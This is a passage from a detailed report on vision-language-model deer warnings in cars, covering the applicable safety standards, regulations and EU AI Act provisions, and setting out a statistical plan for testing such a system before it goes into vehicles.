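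This separation works only if the VLM can't cancel the tone. Suppose the conventional channel responds to 90 of 100 deer. If a VLM reviews every alarm and wrongly cancels 10% of the real ones, only 81 deer trigger a response. If it can only add warnings and it finds half of the ten missed deer, the total rises to 95. But a VLM that can't cancel alarms can't stop the conventional channel's false alarms.

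Greer and colleagues also fed image descriptions from both CLIP and another image model directly into a network that plans the car's path. The planned path became less accurate, and its average error over three seconds rose by 42%. This is one result with one planning network, but it suggests that broad knowledge of a scene doesn't automatically improve decisions that depend on exact positions.

On the other hand, a conventional channel may not respond to hazards that its designers left out. A fixed class list may omit deer, and a lidar grid limited to the car's path won't warn about one at the roadside. The grid also can't show that flashing lights mean an accident ahead. Greer and colleagues used CLIP on about 200 videos of unexpected hazards, including animals, smoke and falling objects, and it needed no separate training for each kind. Many of the hazards were smaller than 50 by 50 pixels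 when a driver would begin to react.

CLIP did best on poor visibility and animals, but poorly on debris and emergency scenes. When either the general phrases or any specific category could trigger an alert, the system alerted at some point in 99% of the hazard videos, but also in 66% of the normal ones. Requiring the general phrases and at least one category to agree lowered these shares to 92% and 30%. An alert at the wrong moment in a hazard video still counted as a success, so these figures may overstate how many hazards the system recognised.

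These results support letting a VLM give early, mild warnings about things the conventional channel doesn't cover, but not letting it control the brakes. For example, it could warn of an "animal near the road" while a deer is still on the verge. Even mild warnings would require far fewer false alarms than there were in this test.

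## Which safety standards and laws apply?

Both standards and laws apply to a deer warning. Standards describe how engineers should develop a product safely. They are usually voluntary, although a carmaker that ignored them could have trouble defending itself after a crash. Laws determine whether the carmaker may sell the car. Four standards matter most, and none of them sets a minimum share of deer that the system has to recognise, so the carmaker has to choose that share and justify it.

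### Broken parts: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. Suppose a memory fault freezes the camera image, so the detector goes on analysing an empty road while a deer walks onto the real one. The carmaker has to rate such a failure in advance on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
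- Exposure runs from E1, for a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, to E4, for one that comes up on almost every drive.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development. The standard assigns the levels with a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

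For someone who drives 300 hours a year, the deer warning might get these ratings, which are only illustrative:

| Failure | S | E | C | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, one animal per 1,000 hours | 2 | 1 | 3 | QM |
| No warning, one animal per 10 hours | 2 | 3 | 3 | B |
| The same, but the driver is watching the road | 2 | 3 | 1 | QM |
| False warning with a lorry close behind | 3 | 3 | 1 | A |

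A carmaker would probably argue for the rating in the third row, on the grounds that the driver is supposed to watch the road anyway, so losing the warning does little harm. This is reasonable if drivers keep watching, but the results from Abe and colleagues on excessive trust suggest that some may not.

The numerical targets in ISO 26262 are for hardware. At ASIL D, the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A detector that labels every deer a horse could still meet this target, because misidentifying an animal is not a hardware failure.

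ISO (2018) is the current edition of the part that contains the risk ratings. A third edition is being developed. Its draft of Part 8, on supporting processes (ISO, 2026), reached the voting stage on 14 October 2026, and ISO lists a working draft of Part 7, on production and operation. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions expected the new edition to include updates for AI and to come out in 2027 at the earliest.

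### Harm without a fault: ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of a design or from misuse that the carmaker could have foreseen. For example, a detector with no class for deer may label a deer as a horse even though nothing has broken.

The carmaker has to look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into a hazard. For the deer warning, these include low sun, grass in front of the animal's legs and a bank that makes the deer seem further away. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. When Volvo had tested only with moose, a hopping kangaroo was an unknown hazardous scenario. Tests in Australia made it a known one, so engineers could work on it. The carmaker aims to shrink the known and unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

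Under ISO 21448, the carmaker defines "acceptable" and collects evidence that the system meets that definition. A carmaker might require at least half of the warnings to be true, which in the earlier example allowed only one false alarm in about 3.8 million checks. Another carmaker could choose a much looser target and follow the same procedure.

The standard focuses mainly on emergency braking and on systems that steer or control speed. Its method works just as well for warnings, but a carmaker could argue that a system that only warns the driver needs less evidence.

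### AI components and safety cases

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. According to the scope given in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, ISO/PAS 8800 describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a company can use to argue that its system is safe.

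ISO/PAS 8800 also covers training and test data. For the deer warning, the carmaker would have to specify what the data must include, such as deer at dusk, from behind and at 100 metres, and check that the data include it. A carmaker relying on nuScenes would struggle to show this because the dataset contains very few animals. But the document doesn't specify how many pictures of deer are enough or how many deer the trained model has to find.

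According to BSI, the document covers the trained model inside the vehicle, for example, but not the development of AI outside the vehicle. If the language model runs in the cloud, as in the 2025 Brazilian prototype, the carmaker would have to consider how its answers affect the car, but the document wouldn't govern how the developer built the model. It can still serve as a reference if no other guidance exists.

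UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It doesn't formally apply to a deer warning, but a carmaker could still use its method. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might claim that its system warns of 90% of deer in time on dry roads at up to 90 km/h. The developer would choose the 90% figure itself, and would then have to support each part of the claim, get an independent assessment and keep checking the claim after release.

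### UN Regulation 171: cars that help with the driving

Many countries, including those in the EU, require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. They base much of this type approval on regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In the United States, carmakers instead certify their own cars, and the government can test them afterwards.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed for sustained periods while the driver supervises. Its introduction mentions warnings as another form of driver assistance, but the regulation doesn't apply to systems that only warn the driver, such as one that announces a deer.

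The regulation is relevant if the language model is part of a system that also helps drive the car, as Sony intends. Such a system must notify the driver in good time when it detects that it is nearing its limits, which is close to what Sony's mildest prompt does. Its messages must also be "unambiguous" and "timely" and must "not lead to confusion". A warning that says "horse" instead of "deer" would probably meet this requirement, but GPT-5's 63-word alert would not.

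Regulation 171 also comes closer than any of the four standards to setting a success rate. The carmaker declares the speed up to which its system can avoid a collision in each scenario, and must show that the system behaves as required in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The approval authority's own check is less strict. It runs each basic test twice and repeats it once if one of those runs fails, so a system that succeeded only 70% of the time would still pass a given test 78% of the time.

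None of the listed scenarios involves an animal. The test targets are cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, and the regulation's guidance on "other road users" lists the same four groups. The form has blank rows where a carmaker can add scenarios. Volvo could use one to declare a speed up to which its cars brake for a moose, but it doesn't have to. If the system detects that the car might hit a deer, it "shall aim to" avoid the collision or make it less severe. UNECE uses that phrase for requirements that a system can't always meet.

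These details come from the original 2024 text. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025) includes a first series of amendments, in force since 26 September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a UN working party sent a second series for a vote in June 2026, although Norway's representative objected that its provisions on hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. Drivers with less to do may pay less attention to the road, which makes it more dangerous if the system misses a deer.

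### Animals in the new rules for self-driving cars

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for cars that drive themselves. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. Carmakers must have an audited system for managing safety and keep monitoring their cars on the road. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the regulations don't cover assisted driving, so they don't cover systems that warn a driver about deer.

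Its requirements are mostly qualitative. For example, a self-driving system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving task, as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This clearly covers a deer on the road, but it sets no minimum detection rate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark.

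That explanation comes from the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), which also record a debate about animals. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The group also noted that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. It postponed the question until a meeting in July, after the vote on the regulations.

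A self-driving car must handle a deer about as well as a competent driver would, but no comparable requirement applies to a car that warns a human driver about the deer.

### Which crash-avoidance tests include an animal?

The best-known candidate, the "moose test", checks whether a car stays stable when the driver swerves suddenly around cones. It doesn't apply to driver warnings because the car doesn't have to detect anything.

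Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Europe, doesn't appear to test for animals either. The scenarios in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (July 2026) involve cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists. Its *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) defines dummies for the same groups, including a child.

Some of the conditions would be useful for a deer warning, though. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) varies the basic scenarios by adding glare, roadside clutter or something that partly blocks the view. Cameras improved to do well in these tests may also detect more deer.

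According to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), Euro NCAP now checks on real roads, instead of only on test tracks, whether cars give drivers accurate speed-limit information. Speed limits are easier to check than deer warnings because they stay in place and anyone can look them up. CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real-world testing* reports that on-road testing will expand to other driver-assistance systems in 2029. Euro NCAP's Michiel van Ratingen also told CarExpert that the organisation is moving from fixed scenarios to ranges of speeds and configurations, so that carmakers can't prepare for one exact test.

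Laws on automatic braking have the same gap:

| Law | What the car has to brake for |
|---|---|
| EU General Safety Regulation (2019) | Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists |
| US rule on automatic emergency braking (2024) | Vehicles and pedestrians |

The US rule, as issued, applies to most new cars from September 2029. It also requires a sound and a visual symbol to warn the driver of an imminent collision. A carmaker could add a spoken sentence from a language model, but that sentence couldn't replace the required signals.

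In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, which is planned to take effect in 2027. Like Regulation 171, it covers systems that control steering and speed together, so it would not apply to a car that only warns the driver about a deer.

An animal test would need an agreed dummy that resembles a deer to every sensor the car might use. Until such a test exists, a carmaker gains no stars or approval by detecting deer better than its competitors.

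### How the EU AI Act treats cars

The EU's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues write that a VLM used as a safety component would be high-risk, so its provider would have to meet requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy (Articles 9 to 15), as well as on monitoring after sale. If the product is a car, the VLM would probably be classed as high-risk, as they write, but its provider would probably not have to meet these requirements.

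Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by a law in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. Cars meet both conditions, because the EU's type-approval regulations for vehicles are in Section B of that annex. But Article 2(2) limits which parts of the Act apply to Section B products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording, which leaves out Articles 9 to 15 and applies only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 and, under certain conditions, some provisions on supervised trials.

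Most of Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act amend other laws. Under these amendments, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces such a clause for aviation. The requirements may therefore reach carmakers later, through type approval, in a form better suited to cars.

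The 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept this arrangement. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and high-risk obligations for AI embedded in products under Annex I begin on 2 August 2028. Even after that date, Articles 9 to 15 won't apply directly to cars, because of Article 2(2).

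The Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, so the company that supplies the language model may have separate duties. These duties apply to the model in general rather than to its accuracy at recognising animals such as deer.

### An assistant sold as a convenience

Suppose a carmaker sells an assistant that comments on the scenery, and never calls it a warning system. The assistant mentions deer by the trees, and the driver slows down. After a few weeks of such remarks, the driver starts to assume that the road is clear when the assistant says nothing.

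The 2026 amendment made the AI Act's definition of a safety component more detailed. The assistant meets the definition if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, the intended purpose includes what the provider states in "promotional or sales materials". A manual that says the assistant is "not a safety feature" would therefore be weak protection if the advertisements show it spotting a deer in time.

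The carmaker has a better case if the advertisements and the manual both present the assistant as a guide to the scenery, because drivers who use it as a warning system are then doing something the carmaker didn't intend. But the part of the definition about failure could still apply. The carmaker would argue that a missed deer leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without the assistant, but this isn't true of a driver who has learned to rely on its remarks. A false remark that makes the driver brake in front of a lorry is harder to defend, because the driver wouldn't have braked without the assistant.

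For a car, though, the label makes less difference under the AI Act than one might expect:

| How the Act classifies the assistant | What applies directly |
|---|---|
| Safety component of a car | The few articles left by Article 2(2) |
| Not a safety component | Mainly transparency rules, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI |

The carmaker does not have to meet Articles 9 to 15 in either case. The label matters more under other rules. ISO 26262 is for safety-related systems, so a team that considers its assistant harmless may never do the standard's risk ratings. ISO 21448 is harder to avoid because it includes foreseeable misuse, and carmakers can easily foresee that drivers will listen when their car mentions a deer. Regulation 171 also requires carmakers to guard against foreseeable misuse and not to mislead customers about what a system can do, but only for systems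 that help with the driving.

Other laws apply whatever the carmaker calls the feature. In the United States, NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. To decide whether a product is defective, courts must consider how the company presented it and how people could be expected to use it. But recalls and lawsuits mostly come after something has gone wrong, and nobody has to test what the assistant says about deer before it goes on sale.

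The assistant's design probably matters more than what it is called. The one Google demonstrated in the Volvo EX60 only answers questions, so drivers are unlikely to assume the road is clear when it says nothing. An assistant that mentions hazards without being asked is in practice a warning system, and a careful carmaker would assess it as one.

### Are more specific rules needed?

Some experts prefer rules that don't name a technology. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick praised the UN's self-driving rules for this in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Technology changes faster than regulations, and a rule written around the VLMs of 2024 would already look dated. The European Parliament also preferred to rely on the laws for each industry. In March 2026 it voted to move the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those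 on medical devices, to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026). The final amendment kept Section A.

There is a good argument that existing standards already cover deer. An animal at the roadside at dusk is an obvious scenario, so a carmaker that never considered it would be applying ISO 21448 poorly. On this view, carmakers should apply that standard properly, and a new one wouldn't help.

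Mahawatta Dona and colleagues argue that driver-assistance features built on VLMs fall outside ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 because these documents contain too little concrete guidance on verifying such systems. This criticism is partly out of date. ISO 21448 replaced ISO/PAS 21448 in 2022, and the analysis they cite for this point is from 2018, six years before ISO/PAS 8800 was published.

The approval authorities' own difficulties are better evidence of a gap in the rules. At the UN forum, one representative pointed out that several regulations, including Regulation 171, require a functional safety assessment, although the UN has no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system. GlobalAutoRegs records that Germany's representative supported setting up a dedicated group. According to the proposal for that group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, carmakers were presenting vehicles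 in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and the authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how those carmakers had developed it.

The group has since produced a draft, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises. The draft describes the risks at each stage of an AI system's life, from specification to use on the road, and gives examples of how to manage them. A related catalogue lists 23 risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One is insufficient test coverage, which would include failing to test a warning system on deer at dusk. Another is distribution shift, where the system encounters conditions unlike those in its training data. The group has until June 2027 to turn the draft into a formal document, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

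This would help authorities ask better questions, but the document is a reference, not a regulation. The group's proposed terms in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* also cover only "regulated automotive safety systems", which probably excludes both the deer warning and the conversational assistant.

The same gap affects software updates. Earlier UN guidance on AI in vehicles, described by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that an update should not significantly change a certified function without a new certification. Carvalho and colleagues found that language models can rate the same scene differently, so replacing the model could change the warnings. But no authority certifies deer warnings, so a carmaker could replace the model without seeking approval.

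A specific rule for warnings is possible. In 2026 the UN forum adopted a regulation on systems that detect and warn drowsy drivers, by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). A similar rule for road hazards could follow the model of Regulation 171. The carmaker could declare which animals its system recognises, at what distance and in what light, and how often it gives a false alarm, and the authority could then check those claims. This would be more useful than setting one recognition rate for all cars, because a system that finds 95% of deer at 30 metres in daylight may find very few at 100 metres at dusk, and a recognition rate doesn't measure false alarms.

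## How could such a system be tested before it goes into cars?

None of the standards and laws described above sets out how to test a deer warning that uses a language model, so a carmaker would have to write its own plan. The seven steps below illustrate such a plan, and the limits in them are examples. The steps are for a car with a camera, an object detector and a language model that words the warning.

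### Step 1: State where the warning works and how often it may fail

The carmaker starts with the ODD, and vague wording causes trouble straight away. Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum, in *ODD-diLLMma*, examined the published conditions of ten commercial driver-assistance systems. Some excluded "rain" and others only "heavy rain", with no clear line between the two. The conditions for openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, didn't even rule out a hiking trail. The deer warning needs conditions that an engineer can measure, such as these:

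- dry roads outside towns, at up to 90 km/h
- deer, moose, wild boar, horses and cattle within 10 metres of the lane
- daylight, dusk (3 to 400 lux) and night, with at least 150 metres of visibility

Wet roads are outside the ODD because the car can't stop within 100 metres on them.

The carmaker then sets a separate limit for each kind of error, since a single combined score would let a low false-alarm rate hide a high miss rate:

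| Error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Miss | Under 1% of animals |
| Harmful misidentification | Under 1% of warnings |
| Late warning (over 0.7 seconds, for an animal first visible at 100 metres) | Under 1% of warnings |
| False alarm | Under one per 1,000 hours |

Calling a deer a bird or naming the wrong side of the road counts as a harmful error, but calling a deer a horse doesn't. The delay ends when the driver hears the first sound. The US rule on automatic braking, reproduced by eCFR, similarly defines the onset of a collision warning as the moment the car first gives it.

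If one animal appears per 1,000 hours, about half of the warnings are true at the false-alarm limit. The other three limits together allow about 3 animals in 100 to go without a correct and timely warning, which is strict by current standards. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues, 2025) describes a deer warning system that uses a thermal camera and no language model. The system's detector missed 4% of the deer in its test images, but a car gets several images of each deer, so the share of animals it misses altogether could be lower.

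### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose the system misses a share p of animals. The chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the "rule of three":

p ≈ 3 / n

So 300 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. The same rule works for false alarms, with hours in place of encounters, so 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm support a rate below one per 1,000 hours.

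A good system can easily fail such a test. One that misses 0.5% of animals, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss. With one miss, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 / n, or 1.6% for 300 encounters, and the carmaker would need about 470 encounters in total to support the 1% limit. The carmaker also has to fix the number of encounters in advance, because the 95% confidence level would no longer hold if it could keep testing until the figures looked good.

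The encounters also have to be independent, because driving past the same deer at the same bend ten times provides much less evidence than encountering ten deer in ten forests.

A low overall rate can still hide a dangerous weakness. If moose at night on a bend make up fewer than 1% of encounters, the system could miss every one of them and still meet the limit. The carmaker might therefore test five species, three kinds of light and three kinds of road separately, which makes 45 combinations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, confirms that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, but each subgroup needs its own 300 encounters:

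5 × 3 × 3 × 300 = 13,500

Spreading 300 encounters over all 45 combinations would leave about seven for each. Even if the system missed none of the seven, that would only support a miss rate below about 35%.

More detailed categories increase the number of test encounters needed. *Final report, A-TEAM phase 2b* (Lundin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) describes a Swedish project with Volvo Cars that analysed 257 crashes between cars and large animals. Combinations of five features, including the car's speed and how far the driver could see past obstructions, gave 216 possible test set-ups for one group of crashes. At 300 encounters each, testing them all would take 64,800 encounters. In practice, a carmaker would have to merge set-ups it expects to give similar results, and justify that judgement.

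### Step 2: Collect recordings the system has never seen

Replaying recordings suits a warning system better than an automatic brake. Braking would change the car's distance from a deer, so later frames of the recording would no longer match. A warning doesn't affect the car's motion until the driver reacts, so engineers can replay the recording up to that moment and log when the sound would have started.

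At one animal every 10 hours on forest roads at dusk, recording 300 encounters takes about 3,000 hours of driving. A hundred cars driving two hours each evening could do this in 15 days. Recording 13,500 encounters at the same rate would take nearly two years, and longer for the rare combinations. The recordings must also include the long stretches without animals, because false alarms occur there.

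Engineers then have to check that the recordings match the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to work in. Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed images from two comma.ai datasets and found that 46.4% and 42.4% fell outside the stated conditions for openpilot, the company's driver-assistance software, often because they showed intersections. These figures probably overstate the problem, because half of the images were sampled from cases where different versions of the software strongly disagreed. Among images where the versions agreed, 23.6% and 11.2% fell outside the stated conditions.

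The labels should come from people who can't see the system's answers. For one test set in *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* (2026), which describes a search tool for driving videos, two people labelled every video and two others checked the labels. Even four people might overlook a deer that the camera barely recorded. Puppala and colleagues cite a study in which thermal imaging found 92.3% of deer and a spotlight survey found 54.4%. A thermal camera on the recording car would therefore help the labellers, even if the cars on sale don't have one.

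All recordings from one place should go into either the training set or the test set, not both, and so should all frames from one video. Otherwise the model can recognise the bend, the bush or the individual deer from its training. *AniDriveQA* may have this flaw. The search tool's developers removed duplicate videos from their training data and kept that data separate from every test set. Puppala and colleagues, by contrast, collected their training images in Mars Hill, North Carolina, and ran their field test there too. The system readily detected deer in that test, but a test in another town would be better evidence that it works elsewhere.

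### Step 3: Test each stage, then the whole chain

Testing the detector, tracker and language model separately shows where an error starts, but not whether the driver gets a useful warning, because the timing of an error may matter more than its size.

Suppose a deer is in view for the last four seconds before the car reaches it, and a detector running at 10 frames a second misses 5 of the 40 frames. Its recall is 87.5% whichever frames it misses, but the timing of the warning depends on which ones they are. If they are scattered over the last two seconds, the tracker has already picked up the deer and the warning has sounded. If they are the first five, the warning starts half a second later, which uses up most of the system's 0.7 seconds.

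Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for damaging errors of this kind in simulated traffic. They hid one vehicle at a time from the software that planned the car's path, and kept the cases that led to a crash. They then shortened each gap in detection until it was barely long enough to cause a crash, and made random changes that raised the detection score while the planner still failed. The resulting errors left the score very high but still caused failures in two different planners. Similar errors often did no harm, so a tester who injected errors at random could easily miss the harmful ones.

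The language model adds random variation, so testers should run each recording several times. The developers of the video search tool rebuilt and reran their system five times, and its top result was correct in 26.8% of searches on one test set, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. For a safety limit, the worst run matters as well as the average. If a system words a warning correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five runs right only 90% of the time. Five runs on one deer still count as one encounter in the rule of three.

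Testers should also vary the text given to the model, for example by changing the order of the objects or the wording of the instructions. Greer and colleagues found with their search phrases that a small change in wording can greatly alter the results. If the model warns of a deer on the right but gives no warning after a harmless change to the text, the original result was partly luck.

### Step 4: Feed in realistic detector errors

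Recordings contain only the errors that the detector happened to make, so testers can inject other errors to see how the later stages respond.

Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, trained a network to imitate the errors of three camera-based detectors on nuScenes scenes. It takes the true positions of the objects and a map, and produces the kind of list that the detector might have returned, including misses, duplicates and objects that aren't there. A set of numbers, z, controls the pattern of errors. For each scene, the network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for these numbers, and the search for bad cases has to stay within a range:

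μ − κσ ≤ z ≤ μ + κσ

A larger κ allows less likely errors. Within that range, the search adjusts z to bring the planned path as close as possible to another object. These are the results for the detector with the largest increase, BEVFormer:

| Input to the path planner | Scenes with a planned collision |
|---|---|
| Real detector output | 3.20% |
| Typical imitated errors | 3.36% |
| Worst errors found, κ = 1 | 4.47% |
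| Worst errors found, κ = 2 | 5.27% |
| Worst errors found, κ = 3 | 6.20% |

The last figure is 85% above the 3.36% for typical errors. For the other two detectors, the increases were 65% and 75%. The errors that caused collisions were on the whole no larger than the real detector's, so the planner was failing on plausible input. However, the team built a simple planner for the test, and counted a "collision" when its three-second plan crossed another object in a recorded scene.

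For the deer warning, the search would look for the longest delay or the most harmful wording instead of a collision. The network would need many examples of the detector's errors on animals, which nuScenes can't supply. The search method would also have to change, because it relies on calculating how a small change in z alters the planner's output, which isn't possible with a cloud-based language model that returns only text. The trial-and-error search that Sadeghi and colleagues used doesn't need this calculation.

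Later work shows more clearly which errors to inject. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of a self-driving car crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with injected errors. Missed objects, blind areas, errors in direction, phantom objects and delays significantly raised the odds of a collision. A sixth type, linear drift, brought the car closer to other vehicles without significantly increasing collisions. A deer warning would need its own ranking of these errors, because a phantom deer affects a human driver differently from a computer.

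Errors should also last for realistic lengths of time. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) injected detection errors at rates similar to those in bad weather. In one setting, the errors came only in two 50-second periods, much as if the car had driven through two banks of fog. The video search study added false objects that lasted one to five frames, removed detections in unbroken blocks, and interrupted tracks for 10 or 20 frames before giving the object a new identity. For the deer, such tests might look like this:

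| Injected error | Response that passes |
|---|---|
| Label switches between deer, horse and cow | "Large animal", with no restart of the track |
| Deer disappears for 10 frames after the first warning | No second warning when it returns |
| A phantom deer lasts three frames | Silence |
| Detector reports the deer on both sides of the road | "Animal ahead", with no side named |

A system can look more robust than it is if part of it never receives the damaged data. When the video search developers deleted half of the detections at random, the share of searches with a correct video in the top ten fell only from 73.2% to 70.2%. But the tool also searched in two other ways that the test left intact, whereas a text-only language model in a car has no such alternative to the detections.

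### Step 5: Use simulated deer, then plastic ones

A simulator can place a deer at exactly 100 metres and repeat the scene thousands of times, including in rain or darkness, without endangering anyone. The value of these tests depends on what the simulator leaves out. *Patronus* (2026) describes a driving system that takes objects' positions directly from the simulator, so it has no missed detections or delays. It even receives the position of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry. The paper calls the resulting scores an upper bound. The system also ignores everything beyond 60 metres, so a deer at 100 metres wouldn't appear in its data.

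For the deer warning, the simulator has to produce camera images that the real detector and language model then process. These images may be too clean, or unrealistic in other ways that affect the test. Agnihotri and colleagues, for example, found that artificial fog was a poor guide to real fog. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compared its findings on robustness with data from a real test vehicle, but only qualitatively.

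A carmaker can measure the gap by recreating recorded encounters in the simulator. Every real miss is either one that the simulator reproduces or one that it doesn't, so:

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + rate of real misses that the simulator fails to reproduce

Suppose the system has no misses in 30,000 simulated encounters, which supports a simulated miss rate below 0.01%. If the simulator also agrees with reality in all 300 recreated encounters, that supports a disagreement rate below 1%. Adding the two gives an upper limit of about 1.01% on the real miss rate. A million more simulated encounters would barely lower this limit, because almost all of it comes from the small number of real encounters. Simulation therefore can't replace real encounters as proof of a low miss rate. It is much better for finding failures, which engineers can then try to reproduce on a track.

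Track tests use a dummy instead of a real deer. The manufacturer's product page *4activeAN*, from 4activeSystems, lists a roe deer that is 96 centimetres tall and weighs 4.5 kilograms, with an optional heated version for infrared cameras. A car may hit the dummies at up to 50 km/h, depending on the animal. That limit is below the 90 km/h in the example, but a warning test doesn't need a collision. The warning has to sound within 0.7 seconds, when the car is still about 82 metres away. If a robot brakes at that point, whether or not the warning has sounded, the car stops about 38 metres short of the dummy.

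Test dummies can cause errors that real animals wouldn't. Lundin and colleagues covered a plastic moose in artificial fur, but the long pile made its head look almost like a dog's, so they painted another copy brown. They tested both at twilight, using a Volvo XC90 with driving robots. If a VLM had called the furry version a dog, the dummy would have caused the error. A very good VLM might also fail the test by correctly recognising the dummy as plastic and giving no warning.

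It is harder to make a dummy animal realistic to radar than to the eye. *Statistical Models of RADAR and LIDAR Returns from Deer* (Buller, Sherony and colleagues, 2016) reports how strongly live deer reflect radar, expressed as an area. The expected value was about 0.04 square metres, but single measurements ranged from 0.0001 to 10. The measurements covered deer that were feeding, walking, running and standing in groups, according to *Measurements of deer with RADAR and LIDAR for active safety systems*. A dummy with one fixed reflection can represent only a small part of that range. A project report published by Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, warns that a dummy's radar echo may differ from the real object's and lead to unexpected reactions in traffic. Repeated impacts may change the echo further, and NHTSA's *vehicle test device radar return characteristics quantifying variability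 and wear* describes measurements of this effect on a dummy car.

An agreed design for animal dummies would at least make test results comparable. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* shows an ISO technical report on animal dummies, with research data and guidelines, as under development.

Three hundred runs past one dummy are good evidence about delay, because the testers know to a fraction of a second when the dummy came into view. They can't establish how often the system misses deer, because they aren't 300 independent encounters with deer.

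### Step 6: Run the system silently in ordinary cars

The carmaker next installs the system in ordinary cars with the sound off, so false alarms can't make drivers brake. The software processes the camera images and logs each warning it would have given. The carmaker learns how the system behaves on school runs, in car parks and on roads that a test team would not have chosen.

The best way to measure false alarms is to run the system in a fleet of test cars. If 100 cars each drive an hour a day, they cover 3,000 hours in a month. The cars need to use different roads, because a car that passes the same bush every morning repeats the same test.

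Waiting for real animals takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out the same problem for self-driving cars. They used the general form of the rule of three:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the confidence level, R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, and n is the number of failure-free miles needed. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

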